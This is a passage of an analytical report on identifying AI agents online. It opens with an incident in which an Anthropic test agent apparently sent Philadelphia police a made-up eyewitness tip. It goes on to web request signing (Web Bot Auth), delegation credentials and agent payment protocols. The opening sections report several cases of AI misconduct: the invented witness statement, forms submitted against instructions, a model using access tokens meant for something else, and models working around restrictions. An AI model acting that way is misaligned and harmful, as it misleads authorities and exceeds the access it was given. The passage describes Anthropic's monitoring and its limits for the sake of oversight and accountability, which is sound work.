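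The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the site gave no description of the perpetrator. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic says Claude was probably just producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible given the task, and the empty fields fit the ban on entering personal data. Either way, the police received a first-person statement from a witness who did not exist.

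Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The tip doesn't fit this description well, because no restriction seems to have blocked the model. A vague task and a gap in the instructions explain it better. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, reports that Anthropic thinks clearer limits on targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures. Anthropic adds that people also give models ambiguous tasks in everyday use, so better-written tests would not remove the problem.

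Other tests also went wrong at the point of submitting a form. In one, Anthropic told Claude to complete forms and stop before the end, but Claude submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic's agents also sent 20 visa applications through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August, according to press reports collected in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none.

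### What the police could see

Neither ABC News nor Bot Mutiny mentions a CAPTCHA or any other challenge on the tip form. An invisible detector may have been running, but if so it did not block the tip. The police had the text and time of the tip, with two fields left blank. Their server would also have received an IP address and a user-agent string, neither of which proves who is behind a request.

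The form saved the tip in the site's records and triggered a notification email, which ended up in a spam folder. The police have not explained why. The filter seems to have acted on the email, so it may have reacted to something that genuine tips share, such as a missing name or the way the site sends its messages. If so, it caught this tip by luck and could also send a genuine one to spam.

Even if the spam filter had not stopped the tip, the tip would probably have only wasted some staff time. It would have gone next to the department's Real-Time Crime Center, whose staff vet tips before passing them on. They would have found that it referred to a description that did not exist and gave no way to contact the sender. Novaknown therefore slightly overstates the filter's role in arguing that the impact was minimal only because the filter held. A false tip that named a real person could have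 done far more damage.

The police found no sign of a breach because the agent had used the form as any member of the public would.

### How the tip came to light

Anthropic found the tip in its own transcripts, the logs of what its models read and do. It had started reviewing old transcripts in July, beginning with cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, followed by one of about 481 million. A first pass over the larger set flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. On 9 September Anthropic reported that it had found nothing as severe as the four break-ins it already knew about. It left lower-risk tests, such as the one with random web pages, until last, and found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it.

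Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police. The police say the company notified them on 7 October and met with them the next day. Anthropic dates the notice to 8 October and says it shared the finding as soon as it had completed its technical review. The police had known nothing about the tip until Anthropic notified them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records. They called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, though by their own dates the delay was closer to twelve weeks.

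The nine days are harder to excuse than the 72. By 28 September, Anthropic understood enough to shut down the testing process that had sent the tip, and it could have sent the police a short warning without finishing a technical review. But the search for the tip accounts for most of the delay.

### What Anthropic changed

When Anthropic shut down the test, it also added a validation step for future ones. It later cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some public evaluations offline, dropped others, and began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It is also changing how it trains its models, though it concedes that training alone is not yet enough.

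Anthropic has built tools that, in its own tests, blocked every case in the report. This was an easy test, since the designers knew which actions the tools had to stop. It would be more useful to know whether the tools can catch a new kind of harmful form submission, which is difficult because a false tip looks much like an honest one. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another Anthropic classifier, which intervenes when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It probably would not have blocked the Philadelphia tip, since the model in that test was supposed to visit real websites.

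Cutting off internet access prevents a repeat in internal evaluations, but not among customers' agents, which need the live web to be useful.

### Analysis: what attribution would have added

No one has tested how better identification would have changed the incident, so any answer is a judgement. Four measures are worth comparing: a challenge such as a CAPTCHA, a signed operator identity, a named contact, and a link between the agent and an individual user.

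Of the four measures, only a challenge on the form might have stopped the tip without anyone knowing whose agent it was. The model was free to choose its own tasks, so it could have dropped this one when it met a puzzle, and many agents in Roundtable's tests declined to try. But another Claude model kept working at PyPI's picture puzzle until the puzzle expired, and solving services are cheap. A challenge would probably have lowered the odds of this tip by a fair amount. It would not have helped anyone trace the tip, and if the model had passed, the police might have had more reason to believe that a person wrote it.

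A signed operator identity would have identified the request as coming from Anthropic's software, if the test system had signed its requests and the site had checked the signatures (the section on Web Bot Auth explains how such schemes work). The site could then have refused signed agents on this form, which would have prevented the incident, or accepted their tips with a label. Because no person looked at the tip until October, a label would have shortened the 72 days only if it had triggered something, such as an alert to staff or an automatic notice to Anthropic.

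Even a late alert would have made the search much easier. Anthropic was looking for unknown incidents among hundreds of millions of transcripts. If the police had sent it the site's address and the minute of the submission, it could have found the right transcript almost immediately. Signatures would also have let the police search their own records for other tips from the same operator. Without them, the police have to rely on Anthropic's word that there was only one. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, quoted by Bot Mutiny, drew a similar lesson from the whole report and called for independent third-party verification.

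A credential helps only if it belongs to the sender. In another case from the report, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map, although the tokens were meant for the map itself. A signing key is harder to obtain than a token in a readable file, but an agent could also use one that wasn't meant for it.

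A named contact, an office at the operator that a site can reach about an agent's conduct, would have helped very little in Philadelphia. The police did not know about the tip, so they had no complaint to make, and Anthropic had no trouble finding the police once it decided to tell them. A contact might have been more useful for the visa forms. If State Department staff had noticed the incomplete application in May and known whom to call, Anthropic might have fixed the problem before its agents sent 19 more in August. But the forms would have had to show that they came from Anthropic, so a contact is most useful together with a signature.

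The White House responded to Anthropic's disclosures with a reporting mandate (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). A duty to report could have shortened the nine days after the discovery, but not the delay before it, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't found.

A link to an individual user would not have helped, because no outside user was behind the tip. Anthropic set the task, ran the agent and kept the logs, so it was both operator and principal and had to answer for what happened. At most, the link would have led to an employee who had started an automated process. The police needed to reach the company, which could stop the test and check for other cases. If a customer had told an agent to invent a witness, the link would have mattered a great deal. The question of how the law divides responsibility between a customer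 and an operator arises in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

### Why a tip line can't ask everyone for a name

The simplest way to make every sender accountable would be to refuse tips without a verified name. This might have stopped the Philadelphia tip, since Anthropic had told the model not to enter personal data. But the homicide site's form lets senders leave the name and contact fields blank, for good reason. A witness to a killing may live on the killer's street, be related to a suspect, or have been somewhere they weren't supposed to be. A promise of confidentiality may not reassure them, because a database can leak and a court can order the police to hand over a record.

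The same goes for lines that take reports of domestic violence or corruption at work, and for services that advise people on addiction or immigration status. These services often most need to hear from the people who have the most to lose from being identified. An identity rule would turn those people away, while a determined liar could still use a stolen or rented identity.

A narrower rule would require agents to identify their operator but let people stay anonymous. This rule is better for a tip line, and it would have caught Anthropic's test if the agent had complied. It has two weaknesses. First, the site must still accept unsigned requests from people's browsers, so a dishonest operator can leave its agent unsigned and pass it off as a person. Second, some witnesses will want to use an agent, for instance because they write poor English or can't manage the form alone. The police would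 learn from the signature only which company the agent came from, but that company may hold the witness's account details and a transcript of what they said, so the witness's anonymity would depend on the company's records.

Tip lines have so far been able to accept tips from unknown senders because staff can judge a tip by whether its details prove true. How long that remains practical depends on the number of fake tips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line receives 1,000 genuine tips a year, a new identity check would deter 3% of the people who send them, and staff take five minutes to discard a fake. If the check stops 100 fakes a year, staff save about eight hours of work, but the line loses 30 genuine tips, any of which might have solved a case. If it stops 100,000, staff save more than 8,000 hours, roughly the work of four full-time employees, and without the check genuine tips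 might sit unread in the queue. One false tip in July is far below that level, but agents make it much easier to send fake tips in such numbers.

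## Web Bot Auth: signed requests that let a website recognise an agent

If Anthropic had signed its test agent's requests with Web Bot Auth, the false tip would have reached the Philadelphia police with three extra HTTP headers. Their server could have used these to verify, within about a second, that someone holding the private key for one of Anthropic's published keys had signed the request.

Web Bot Auth is a scheme for signing the requests that bots send to websites, and an IETF working group is turning it into a standard. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google describe the September 2026 version in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). They want a site to be able to recognise a party it has dealt with before, even if the two arranged nothing in advance.

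### How an agent signs a request

Suppose the company behind the restaurant-booking agent owns the domain bookings.example. It creates a private and a public key and puts the public one in a file at a fixed place on that domain. A booking then works like this:

1. The agent's software writes out a short text containing chosen parts of the request, such as the name of the restaurant's site, along with the current time and an expiry time.
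2. It signs that text with the private key.
3. It sends the request with three added headers, which are lines of information that travel ahead of the content. Signature-Agent gives the address of the keys, Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, and Signature holds the signature itself.
4. The restaurant's server reads the address, fetches the key file over an encrypted connection and picks out the right public key.
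5. The server rebuilds the text from the request as it arrived and checks the signature against it.

The server keeps a copy of the key file, so it doesn't have to fetch the file again for the next booking. A company such as Cloudflare can also check the signatures for the sites behind its network.

The table below breaks one booking into its parts. It follows an example from Meunier and Major in which the signature is valid for a little over three hours.

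| Part of the request | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | bookings.example | Tells the server where the keys are; the signature covers this line, so nobody can relabel the request as another operator's |
| Site name | restaurant.example | Stops anyone who copies the signature from using it at another site |
| Created | Friday, 9:00 a.m. | Shows how old the signature is |
| Expires | Friday, 12:05 p.m. | Stops anyone from using a copy after lunch |
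| Key identifier | A fingerprint of the public key | Picks the right key when the file lists several |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | Lets the server ignore signatures that software made for other purposes |
| Signature | A long string of characters | Fails the check if a covered part has changed or the signer lacked the private key |

By default, a Web Bot Auth signature doesn't cover the body of a request, which contains details such as "table for two, Friday, eight o'clock". To protect the body, the agent must add a fingerprint of it, called a digest, and sign that too. Without the digest, someone who handles the request on its way could change Friday to Saturday and the signature check would still succeed. Meunier and Major made the digest optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and because a mandatory one would force software to hold each body in memory before sending it.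 This default is sensible for crawlers but poor for agents that fill in forms.

If a request is unsigned, or its signature covers too few parts of it, the restaurant's server may refuse it and specify which parts the agent should sign.

The server also has to record which address each key came from. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at its own address and visits the restaurant's website once, so that the server stores the key. The attacker then sends a second request that names bookings.example but is signed with the attacker's key. A server that looks up keys by fingerprint alone would find the key, accept the signature and attribute the visit to the booking company. The company could not notice or stop this, because the server would never fetch its key file. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to look up the address and the key together.

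Fetching the file is risky because the visitor chooses its address. An attacker could direct the server to an enormous file or to an address inside the restaurant's private network. Meunier and Major recommend that servers limit the file's size and the time they wait for it, and refuse private addresses.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key listed at the named address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anybody authorised the request. It also doesn't show that the key's holder sent this copy of the request, because someone else may have recorded and resent it.

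The encrypted connection to the key file shows that whoever controls the address vouches for the key. The site needs outside knowledge to link that address to a company. The Philadelphia police would probably recognise Anthropic's main domain, but a domain registered last week under an unfamiliar name would pass the same check, and they would learn almost nothing from it. The false tip would have passed as easily as an honest one, since the check doesn't examine a request's content.

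At a meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland pointed out that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). An impostor might then claim a respected crawler's visits as its own. The September version mostly prevents this, because every signature must now cover the line that names the true address, and the impostor can't produce new signatures without the private key. Meunier and Major also recommend, but don't require, that operators sign the key file itself to show that they hold the matching private keys.

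A signature tells the restaurant which company runs the booking agent, but not which diner the agent is acting for. This is deliberate, as the charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page includes AI agents that act for end users in the group's scope but excludes authenticating those users. So if one diner books six tables and doesn't show up, and the restaurant blocks bookings.example, it turns away all the company's other customers, much as it would by blocking a shared IP address. The restaurant does better to complain to the company, which can look up the diner in its own records. This only works if the company cares what the restaurant thinks of it.

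The company could in principle give every diner a separate key, so that the restaurant could block one person. Meunier and Major warn that such a key would also let sites track the diner across the web, and they suggest using keys for a role, a company or an automated system instead. This is only advice, as they removed the formal wording that IETF documents use for requirements and recommendations.

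A request can carry two signatures without showing that one signer authorised the other. Meunier and Major describe a case in which Alice's agent uses a browser on another company's servers. The agent signs the request, and the browser adds a second signature that covers the agent's. The site can verify that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it, let alone what Alice wanted. Meunier and Major leave delegation to other documents. Visa builds on these signatures for card payments, as described in the next section.

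### Copied signatures and stolen keys

A signature that covers only the site's name and the key address works for any request to that site until it expires. Someone who copies it from an agent's request for a restaurant's opening hours can attach it to any number of booking requests. Encryption hides the signature from strangers on the network, but people who run a proxy, people who can read a server's logs, and the maker of any tool a user pastes it into may see it.

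Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Someone who stole a signature could still use it to send one request a second for that long, or 86,400 requests in the booking company's name, and the restaurant would blame the company for the no-shows.

If the agent's signature also covers the page, the type of request and a digest of the body, a thief who copies it can only repeat the same booking. A nonce, a number that the agent uses once, can prevent that too, because the server refuses any number it has already seen. This is hard for a site that runs on many machines, because they must all share one list of used numbers and update it instantly. Otherwise, if two copies of a request arrive at different data centres at the same moment, the site will accept both. Meunier and Major let each site decide whether to require nonces.

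A stolen private key is worse, because the thief can sign new requests. Web Bot Auth gives the operator no way to notify sites that a key has been revoked, so the operator can only delete the key from its file and wait for sites to fetch the file again. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, the operator tells servers to keep their copy for a day. If the restaurant's server fetched the file at 9:00 on Monday and the company deleted the key at 9:05, the thief could go on booking tables until 9:00 on Tuesday.

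Meunier and Major mention short signature lifetimes as the only measure that acts faster. These limit the damage from a copied signature but do little against someone who has the key and can sign again. Telling servers to keep the file for an hour would help more, but each server could then fetch it up to 24 times a day.

Servers must also keep their old copy of the file when a fetch fails. Otherwise an outage at the booking company would make its agents unrecognisable everywhere at once. But an outage just after a theft could keep the stolen key working for longer.

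### New addresses and unsigned visitors

An operator with a bad reputation can drop its address and sign from a new one. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Losing an address therefore hurts only an operator that has built a good reputation under it. A booking company that thousands of restaurants trust would lose a lot if they blocked it, but a ticket scalper who makes $30 on each resale can treat a new domain as a business expense.

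A site should therefore trust an unfamiliar signed address no more than it trusts an unsigned visitor, because abusers would start signing too if a signature alone were enough to gain access.

Most requests carry no signature. According to Meunier and Major, an unsigned request gives a server no information about its sender, who may be a person, an honest bot or a disguised bot. They add that the standard gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently.

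That is true while few honest bots sign, but less so as more do. As an invented example, suppose a site's detector has spotted 1,000 bots, half of them honest and half abusive. If 400 of the honest ones start signing, 600 unsigned bots remain, of which 500 are abusive. The chance that an unsigned bot is abusive has risen from 50% to 83%. The site now has more reason to block the 100 honest bots that still don't sign, even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

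### Agent cards, registries and verified-bot lists

The restaurant needs someone to contact as well as an address. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that operators publish an agent card, a small file that describes the bot. It can include the bot's name, a link to a page about it and an email address for complaints. With that email address and a signature, State Department staff would have known whom to contact about Anthropic's visa forms. Operators can also use the card to claim that the bot obeys robots.txt, and to state whether a user triggers each visit or the bot crawls by itself, how the data will be used and how many requests a second to expect. The paper's sample card describes a bot that collects cat pictures and makes an average of ten requests a second.

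In this proposal, a registry is a plain list of addresses where sites can find cards or key files. Anyone can keep one, for example on GitHub, and may restrict access to it. A site that loads the list can recognise the bots on it before they first visit.

The operator writes its own card, and neither proposal makes anyone responsible for checking it. Guerreiro and colleagues say sites must not treat the card's claims as verified behaviour, and warn that malicious actors may put details that aren't theirs in a registry. A valid card shows only that whoever controls the address published it, so a bot can promise to obey robots.txt, sign every request correctly and still ignore robots.txt. A careful site would compare the card with its own logs, using the signature to group the bot's visits under one address.

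In practice, much of the checking is done by companies that keep verified-bot lists, their own records of bots they have identified. Cloudflare has such a list, and its October 2026 checks on how the listed bots behave are closer to what the restaurant cares about than a signature is. But Cloudflare sets its own rules for these checks, and the working group's charter excludes tracking or assigning reputation.

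The card proposal is also less mature than the signing protocol. As of its 27 October 2026 version, the working group had not adopted it, most of the privacy section was unwritten, and the format for request rates was undecided. The two documents also disagree about the extra setting with which a request would point to a card. Guerreiro and colleagues write that the protocol bans this setting, but Meunier and Major's September text defines it.

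### Early adoption and late standards

Companies began using signatures before the standard was finished. *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, reports that OpenAI signs the requests of Operator, its agent that uses a browser, and that Google is experimenting with signatures for Google-Agent. It also lists Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall AWS WAF and the hosting company Vercel as already checking signatures. The explainer refers to 30 April 2026 as a future deadline, so these companies had probably started by that spring. A blog is weak evidence for what large companies do, but Meunier and Major confirm that signatures are in use, since they tell servers how to handle an older form of the Signature-Agent header that some deployments still send.

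Signature checks by firewalls and hosting companies matter more than the short list suggests, because many websites could rely on them. A restaurant is unlikely to write its own verification code, but it may already be a customer of a company that checks signatures. Operators can add signatures to their agents' requests fairly easily, since programmers have released signing software in languages such as Python, PHP, Ruby and Rust.

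The working group has moved more slowly than the companies. The IESG, the steering group that approves IETF standards, announced the working group on 23 October 2025 in *WG Action* (2025) and set three deadlines for sending it documents. The IETF's history of the group gives the exact dates.

| Document | Due at the IESG | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol for authenticating bots | 30 April 2026 | Became a working-group draft on 1 September 2026 |
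| Way to convey more about a bot | 30 April 2026 | Card proposal still an individual draft on 27 October 2026 |
| Guide to operating the system | 31 August 2026 | No document listed in early September 2026 |

The group missed the two April deadlines by months and appears to have missed the August one. The IETF's history of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that the group adopted the draft a day after the August deadline, and a group adopts a draft well before it sends the finished text for approval.

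Some of the delay probably stems from the meeting in Montréal on 4 November 2025, twelve days after the group formed. Several participants objected to the proposals and asked what problem they were meant to solve. The chairs skipped the detailed presentations, and co-chair David Schinazi conceded that they had perhaps moved too early and that many in the room disagreed with the charter.

### The worry about gatekeepers

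Daniel Gillmor raised the most concrete objection in Montréal. He gave the example of Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products for shoppers, sending a bot to a shop's website to see what prices an anonymous person would get. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices or block it. Samuel Schlesinger found the case very compelling and said it would be a bad outcome if the group's work enabled a site to block such a bot. Rescorla and Barnes make the same objection in their proposal for Anonymous Bot Authentication, which would limit bots without identifying them (covered in a later section).

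Signing is voluntary, but if the bot left its requests unsigned, it would be among the 100 honest bots in the earlier calculation, which look worse as more other bots sign.

Gillmor also argued that if sites and bots will keep trying to outwit each other either way, Web Bot Auth would amount to a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper agreed that commercial actors would be fine and wanted the group to focus on well-meaning independent operators with little money. She also doubted that sites can tell much about a bot's behaviour from its identity. Mark Nottingham, who had presented the original case for the work, acknowledged that bots might become more centralised as reputations build up. Meunier replied to the critics that he and his colleagues also wanted bots to have fair access to the internet.

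This worry came up before the group formed. Minutes in IETF's *Web Bot Auth BOF* record that Nottingham told a preparatory meeting in July 2025 that the result shouldn't make it harder to introduce new bots. An automatic summary of the same meeting, *webbotauth* (2025), mentions concern that the scheme would push people towards services that offer the necessary functions.

The *DRAFT Charter*, an early version, called for particular attention to barriers for new bots and sites and ruled out any new "choke points" around the identity of clients other than browsers. The approved charter is milder. It asks the group to consider the added burden and to take care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks". It also says the operating guide will address effects on the openness of the web, but the group had no document for that guide in early September.

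The protocol itself meets the charter's standard. No central authority hands out keys, and a student with a domain can sign requests the same way OpenAI does. A bottleneck is more likely to form around the verified-bot lists. A new booking company can sign requests from its first day, but restaurants won't know its address, and many will leave the decision to their firewall provider. If a handful of firewall companies protect most restaurants' websites, the newcomer has to persuade those companies, and their criteria matter more to it than the standard does. The charter's exclusion of reputation keeps the IETF from judging bots, but it also means the group won't write rules for admission to these lists or for appeals by bots left off them.

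Gillmor's fast lane therefore seems likely wherever sites treat unlisted bots badly, even if every part of the protocol stays open. It would be less of a problem if sites used signatures mainly to limit or complain about particular bots and judged unfamiliar ones by their behaviour. The IETF (2026) agenda for the group's July 2026 meeting set aside 40 minutes for signatures and 40 for Anonymous Bot Authentication.

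### Tests that admit agents

A signature can't show that a visitor is an AI agent. The booking company can use the same key to sign a request written by a language model, a script or an employee. This hardly matters to most sites, since a no-show costs the restaurant the same in each case, but it does matter to a site that wants only agents, such as a forum where language models talk to one another or an experiment that compares how different agents bargain.

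Proof-of-Agentness and aCAPTCHA reverse the CAPTCHA's original aim by testing whether a language model is taking part. aCAPTCHA uses a time limit, which makes this kind of test plausible. Questions freshly worded in ordinary language are too varied for a simple script to answer, and a few seconds is too short for a person to read a long passage and write a careful answer.

People can get round such a test the way bots get round CAPTCHAs, by passing the question on to be answered elsewhere. A small program can forward the question to a language model and send back the reply, and a person or a script can then carry on without the model. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs a tenth of a cent. The test then shows that a model was available when the question arrived, but the person or script may have decided everything else. Asking again at unpredictable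 moments would make this more awkward, but it would also slow down genuine agents.

Passing the test doesn't tell the site who runs the agent either. A site that wants to know both could require the agent to send its answer in a signed request, with a digest so that the signature covers the answer. The site would then know which operator's key had signed the answer, but not whether a person had asked the agent to visit the site.

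## Delegation credentials and card payments: showing for whom an agent acts

A Web Bot Auth signature identifies the company behind a restaurant-booking agent, but not the diner it is booking for. Identifying the diner requires a delegation credential, a signed record in which a principal (here, the diner) gives an agent limited authority to act. The agent also needs an identifier so that the record refers only to that agent.

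### An ID for each agent

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed IDs for individual instances of AI systems. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one conversation with one user. Its ID would consist of a unique identifier and some attributes, such as the operator's name, safety certificates or past incidents. They compared the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to find the maintenance history of a particular Boeing 747.

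This level of detail is useful because two instances of the same model can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. If both work for the same customer, a customer account doesn't distinguish them. IDs could also record which agent created which. If an agent splits a fraud among 20 sub-agents, an investigator who catches one could trace it to the original agent, and then to the other 19.

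Encryption prevents anyone from altering an ID on its way to a site, and a digital signature shows who wrote it. It is harder to show that the ID belongs to the agent presenting it, because an attacker can copy a genuine ID and attach it to another agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that sites could let agents skip CAPTCHAs in exchange for an ID, which the sites could use to track abuse. But they recommend only limited trials for now and want services to stay open to agents without IDs.

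An agent's ID doesn't have to name the person or company behind it. Linking the agent to them is a separate step, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls identity binding. Someone checks an identity and then links it to the agent or its actions, much as a vehicle registry links a licence plate to a driver. The site doesn't have to see the name, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when a case requires, as internet providers do with customers' details in criminal investigations. A whistleblower would most want to know who may ask for a name and on what grounds, but the paper leaves this open.

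The intermediary also has to do its job. In the same paper, Chan and colleagues recall TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and often didn't check them. One researcher found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

### Three tokens and a $400 flight

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how a website could check that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted what it is about to do. They build on two widely used systems. OAuth 2.0 lets a calendar app read someone's flight bookings without learning their airline password. OpenID Connect lets a login provider confirm a user's identity to another site, as happens with "Log in with Google" buttons.

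Suppose that on Monday a traveller tells an agent to buy a flight from Boston to Chicago for under $400 before Friday. The traveller logs in to the login provider and registers the agent there, or the agent's supplier registers it automatically. The traveller then signs a delegation token. On Wednesday the agent finds a seat for $385 and presents three tokens to the airline.

| Token | Where it comes from | What it contains | What the airline checks |
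|---|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The login provider issues and signs it, as for any login | A reference to the traveller's account | Whether the provider confirms it |
| Agent-ID token | Registration of the agent with the provider | An identifier for the agent, perhaps with its abilities and limitations | Whether it belongs to a registered agent |
| Delegation token | The traveller signs it | One flight, Boston to Chicago, under $400, valid until Thursday night | The signature, the expiry time and whether this purchase fits the limits |

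The delegation token also contains references to the other two tokens, so nobody can attach the traveller's permission to a different agent. It may include an address where the airline can check whether the traveller has withdrawn the permission.

If the fare has risen to $410 by Wednesday, the airline should refuse the sale, even if the agent keeps trying to buy the ticket. It couldn't enforce the limit if the user had only typed "spend no more than $400" into the agent's instructions, which the airline never sees. But the airline has to enforce a limit that loses it a sale. South and colleagues acknowledge that when another party applies the rules, that party's reliability becomes a critical point of failure.

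The airline that sells the ticket needs the traveller's name anyway, so the ID token reveals little extra to it. The traveller loses more privacy if four other airlines demand the tokens just to show their fares. The spending limit also gives information away, because an airline that sees "under $400" before it quotes a price has good reason to quote $399. The login provider may learn the most, since it takes part in every check and can compile a list of the sites the agent has used. South and colleagues suggest giving each site a different pseudonym, or using credentials that the traveller holds and can disclose in part. Both would make the system more complicated.

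Somebody also has to turn the traveller's sentence into rules that ordinary software can apply. South and colleagues propose that a language model draft the rules and the traveller approve them, because they consider plain language too imprecise to enforce on its own. They leave testing how reliably models write such rules to later work. Asking the traveller to approve every step isn't a safe alternative, since people who see many prompts begin to approve them without reading.

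### Handing the task to a second agent

The traveller's agent might pass the booking on to a travel company's agent. In South and colleagues' scheme, the second agent would restate the limits in a form that software can check, for instance "one ticket, Boston to Chicago, at most $399.99, until Thursday night". The traveller or the first agent would then approve this version. This would give the two agents a clear record of their agreement, but the airline would have a problem, because the second agent visits its site while the delegation token refers to the first.

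Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources. They describe an extension of OAuth in which an agent exchanges the user's token for a new one that lists the user and the agent separately, so a site can see both. This works well for a single handover from a user to an agent. But as of April 2026, they found no deployed protocol that could prove, at the third or fourth handover, which person had authorised which agent to do what.

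When one agent passes a task to another, the second agent's permissions should be the same as the first's or narrower. Software can easily check that $300 is less than $400, but it can't easily check whether "economy travel" falls within "flights under $400". Otsuka and colleagues report that services have no shared vocabulary for such comparisons.

Even if every handover follows this rule, total spending can grow. Suppose the first agent asks three specialists to find a ticket and gives each a limit of $400. If each buys one within its limit, the traveller may end up with three tickets and a bill of almost $1,200. The specialists therefore need a shared budget. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that sets money aside from the overall limit before an agent gets permission to buy, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card.

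Engineers haven't settled on a format for such permissions. IETF's *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (2026), a February draft, adds delegation chains to OAuth. IETF's *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), a September draft, puts the agent's mandate, constraints and validity period into a container built on different technology. Neither is a finished standard. Another draft that Otsuka and colleagues examined still had "TODO Security" in place of a security analysis.

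Most organisations use much cruder methods. In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, which Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% ran their agents on shared API keys, which work like one password for several programs. Only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities. An organisation can't tell from a shared key which of its agents acted, let alone for whom.

### Visa's list of approved agents

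Delegation is easier to introduce for card payments because banks have to verify their customers' identities, so much of the checking has already happened. A cardholder can dispute a charge with the bank that issued the card, and the merchant can respond with evidence under the card network's rules. An airline can therefore sell a ticket to a stranger's agent if it has good reason to expect the bank to pay.

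Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, a merchant's main task is to check a signature that the agent attaches to its request. The signature follows the same technical standard as Web Bot Auth. But Visa also approves agents itself, and merchants check signatures against its registry, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

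The agent also sends information about the purchase. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* lists a signal that the agent wants to look at or buy a specific product, data on whether the customer has an account or has dealt with the merchant before, and optional payment details. In the flight example, the airline could recognise the traveller as an existing customer and provide what Visa's *From bot to buyer* calls "a logged-in experience". The agent can pay with a token that stands in for the card number.

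According to Visa's description, the agent makes these signatures. They show that Visa has approved the agent, but they don't prove that the traveller asked for this flight or set a $400 limit. The airline has to trust that an approved agent wouldn't invent an order.

### Signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, adds a record of what the traveller permitted. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the permission into two signed records called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. A mandate is "open" while it contains only the user's conditions and "closed" once it refers to a specific purchase.

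The flight would work like this:

1. On Monday the agent drafts two open mandates. One lists acceptable airlines and flights. The other sets a maximum of $399.99, specifies the card and allows payment until Thursday. Both contain the agent's public key.
2. The traveller reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs ordinary code without a language model, and confirms them with a face scan, for example. The trusted surface signs both mandates.
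3. On Wednesday the agent finds one of the listed flights for $385, and the airline signs an offer at that price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates, which contain digests of the airline's offer and of Monday's open mandates.
5. The traveller's wallet company checks the payment against the limits and releases a payment token for this purchase only.
6. The airline checks the flight against the Checkout Mandate, and its payment processor checks the token. Both send signed receipts.

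If the traveller is present on Wednesday, they can look at the final offer and approve the closed mandates directly. An airline that is unsure what the traveller wants can also require them to do this.

The order of these steps protects the traveller's bargaining position, because the airline commits to a price before it receives any mandate, and the $399.99 limit goes to the payment side. In the earlier version 0.1 of AP2, the agent sent the merchant a signed description of what the user wanted before the merchant made an offer. One example included a $1,000 budget for two concert tickets, which gave the merchant a reason to charge the full amount.

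The current version also hides the parts of a mandate that a recipient doesn't need. The airline sees its own name on the list of permitted sellers but not its competitors'. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also allows dummy entries, so that the airline can't count its competitors on the list.

Either the traveller or the company that provides the agent can sign the open mandates. The traveller signs with a credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank. AP2's *Agent Authorization* doesn't specify how people get these credentials, leaving that to other standards. The company signs with its own key once it has the traveller's consent, and the sample open mandates in AP2's documentation carry a key of this kind. When the company signs, the airline has only the company's word that the traveller agreed, which would be weak evidence if the traveller later blamed that same company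 for the purchase.

### Who pays for a disputed charge

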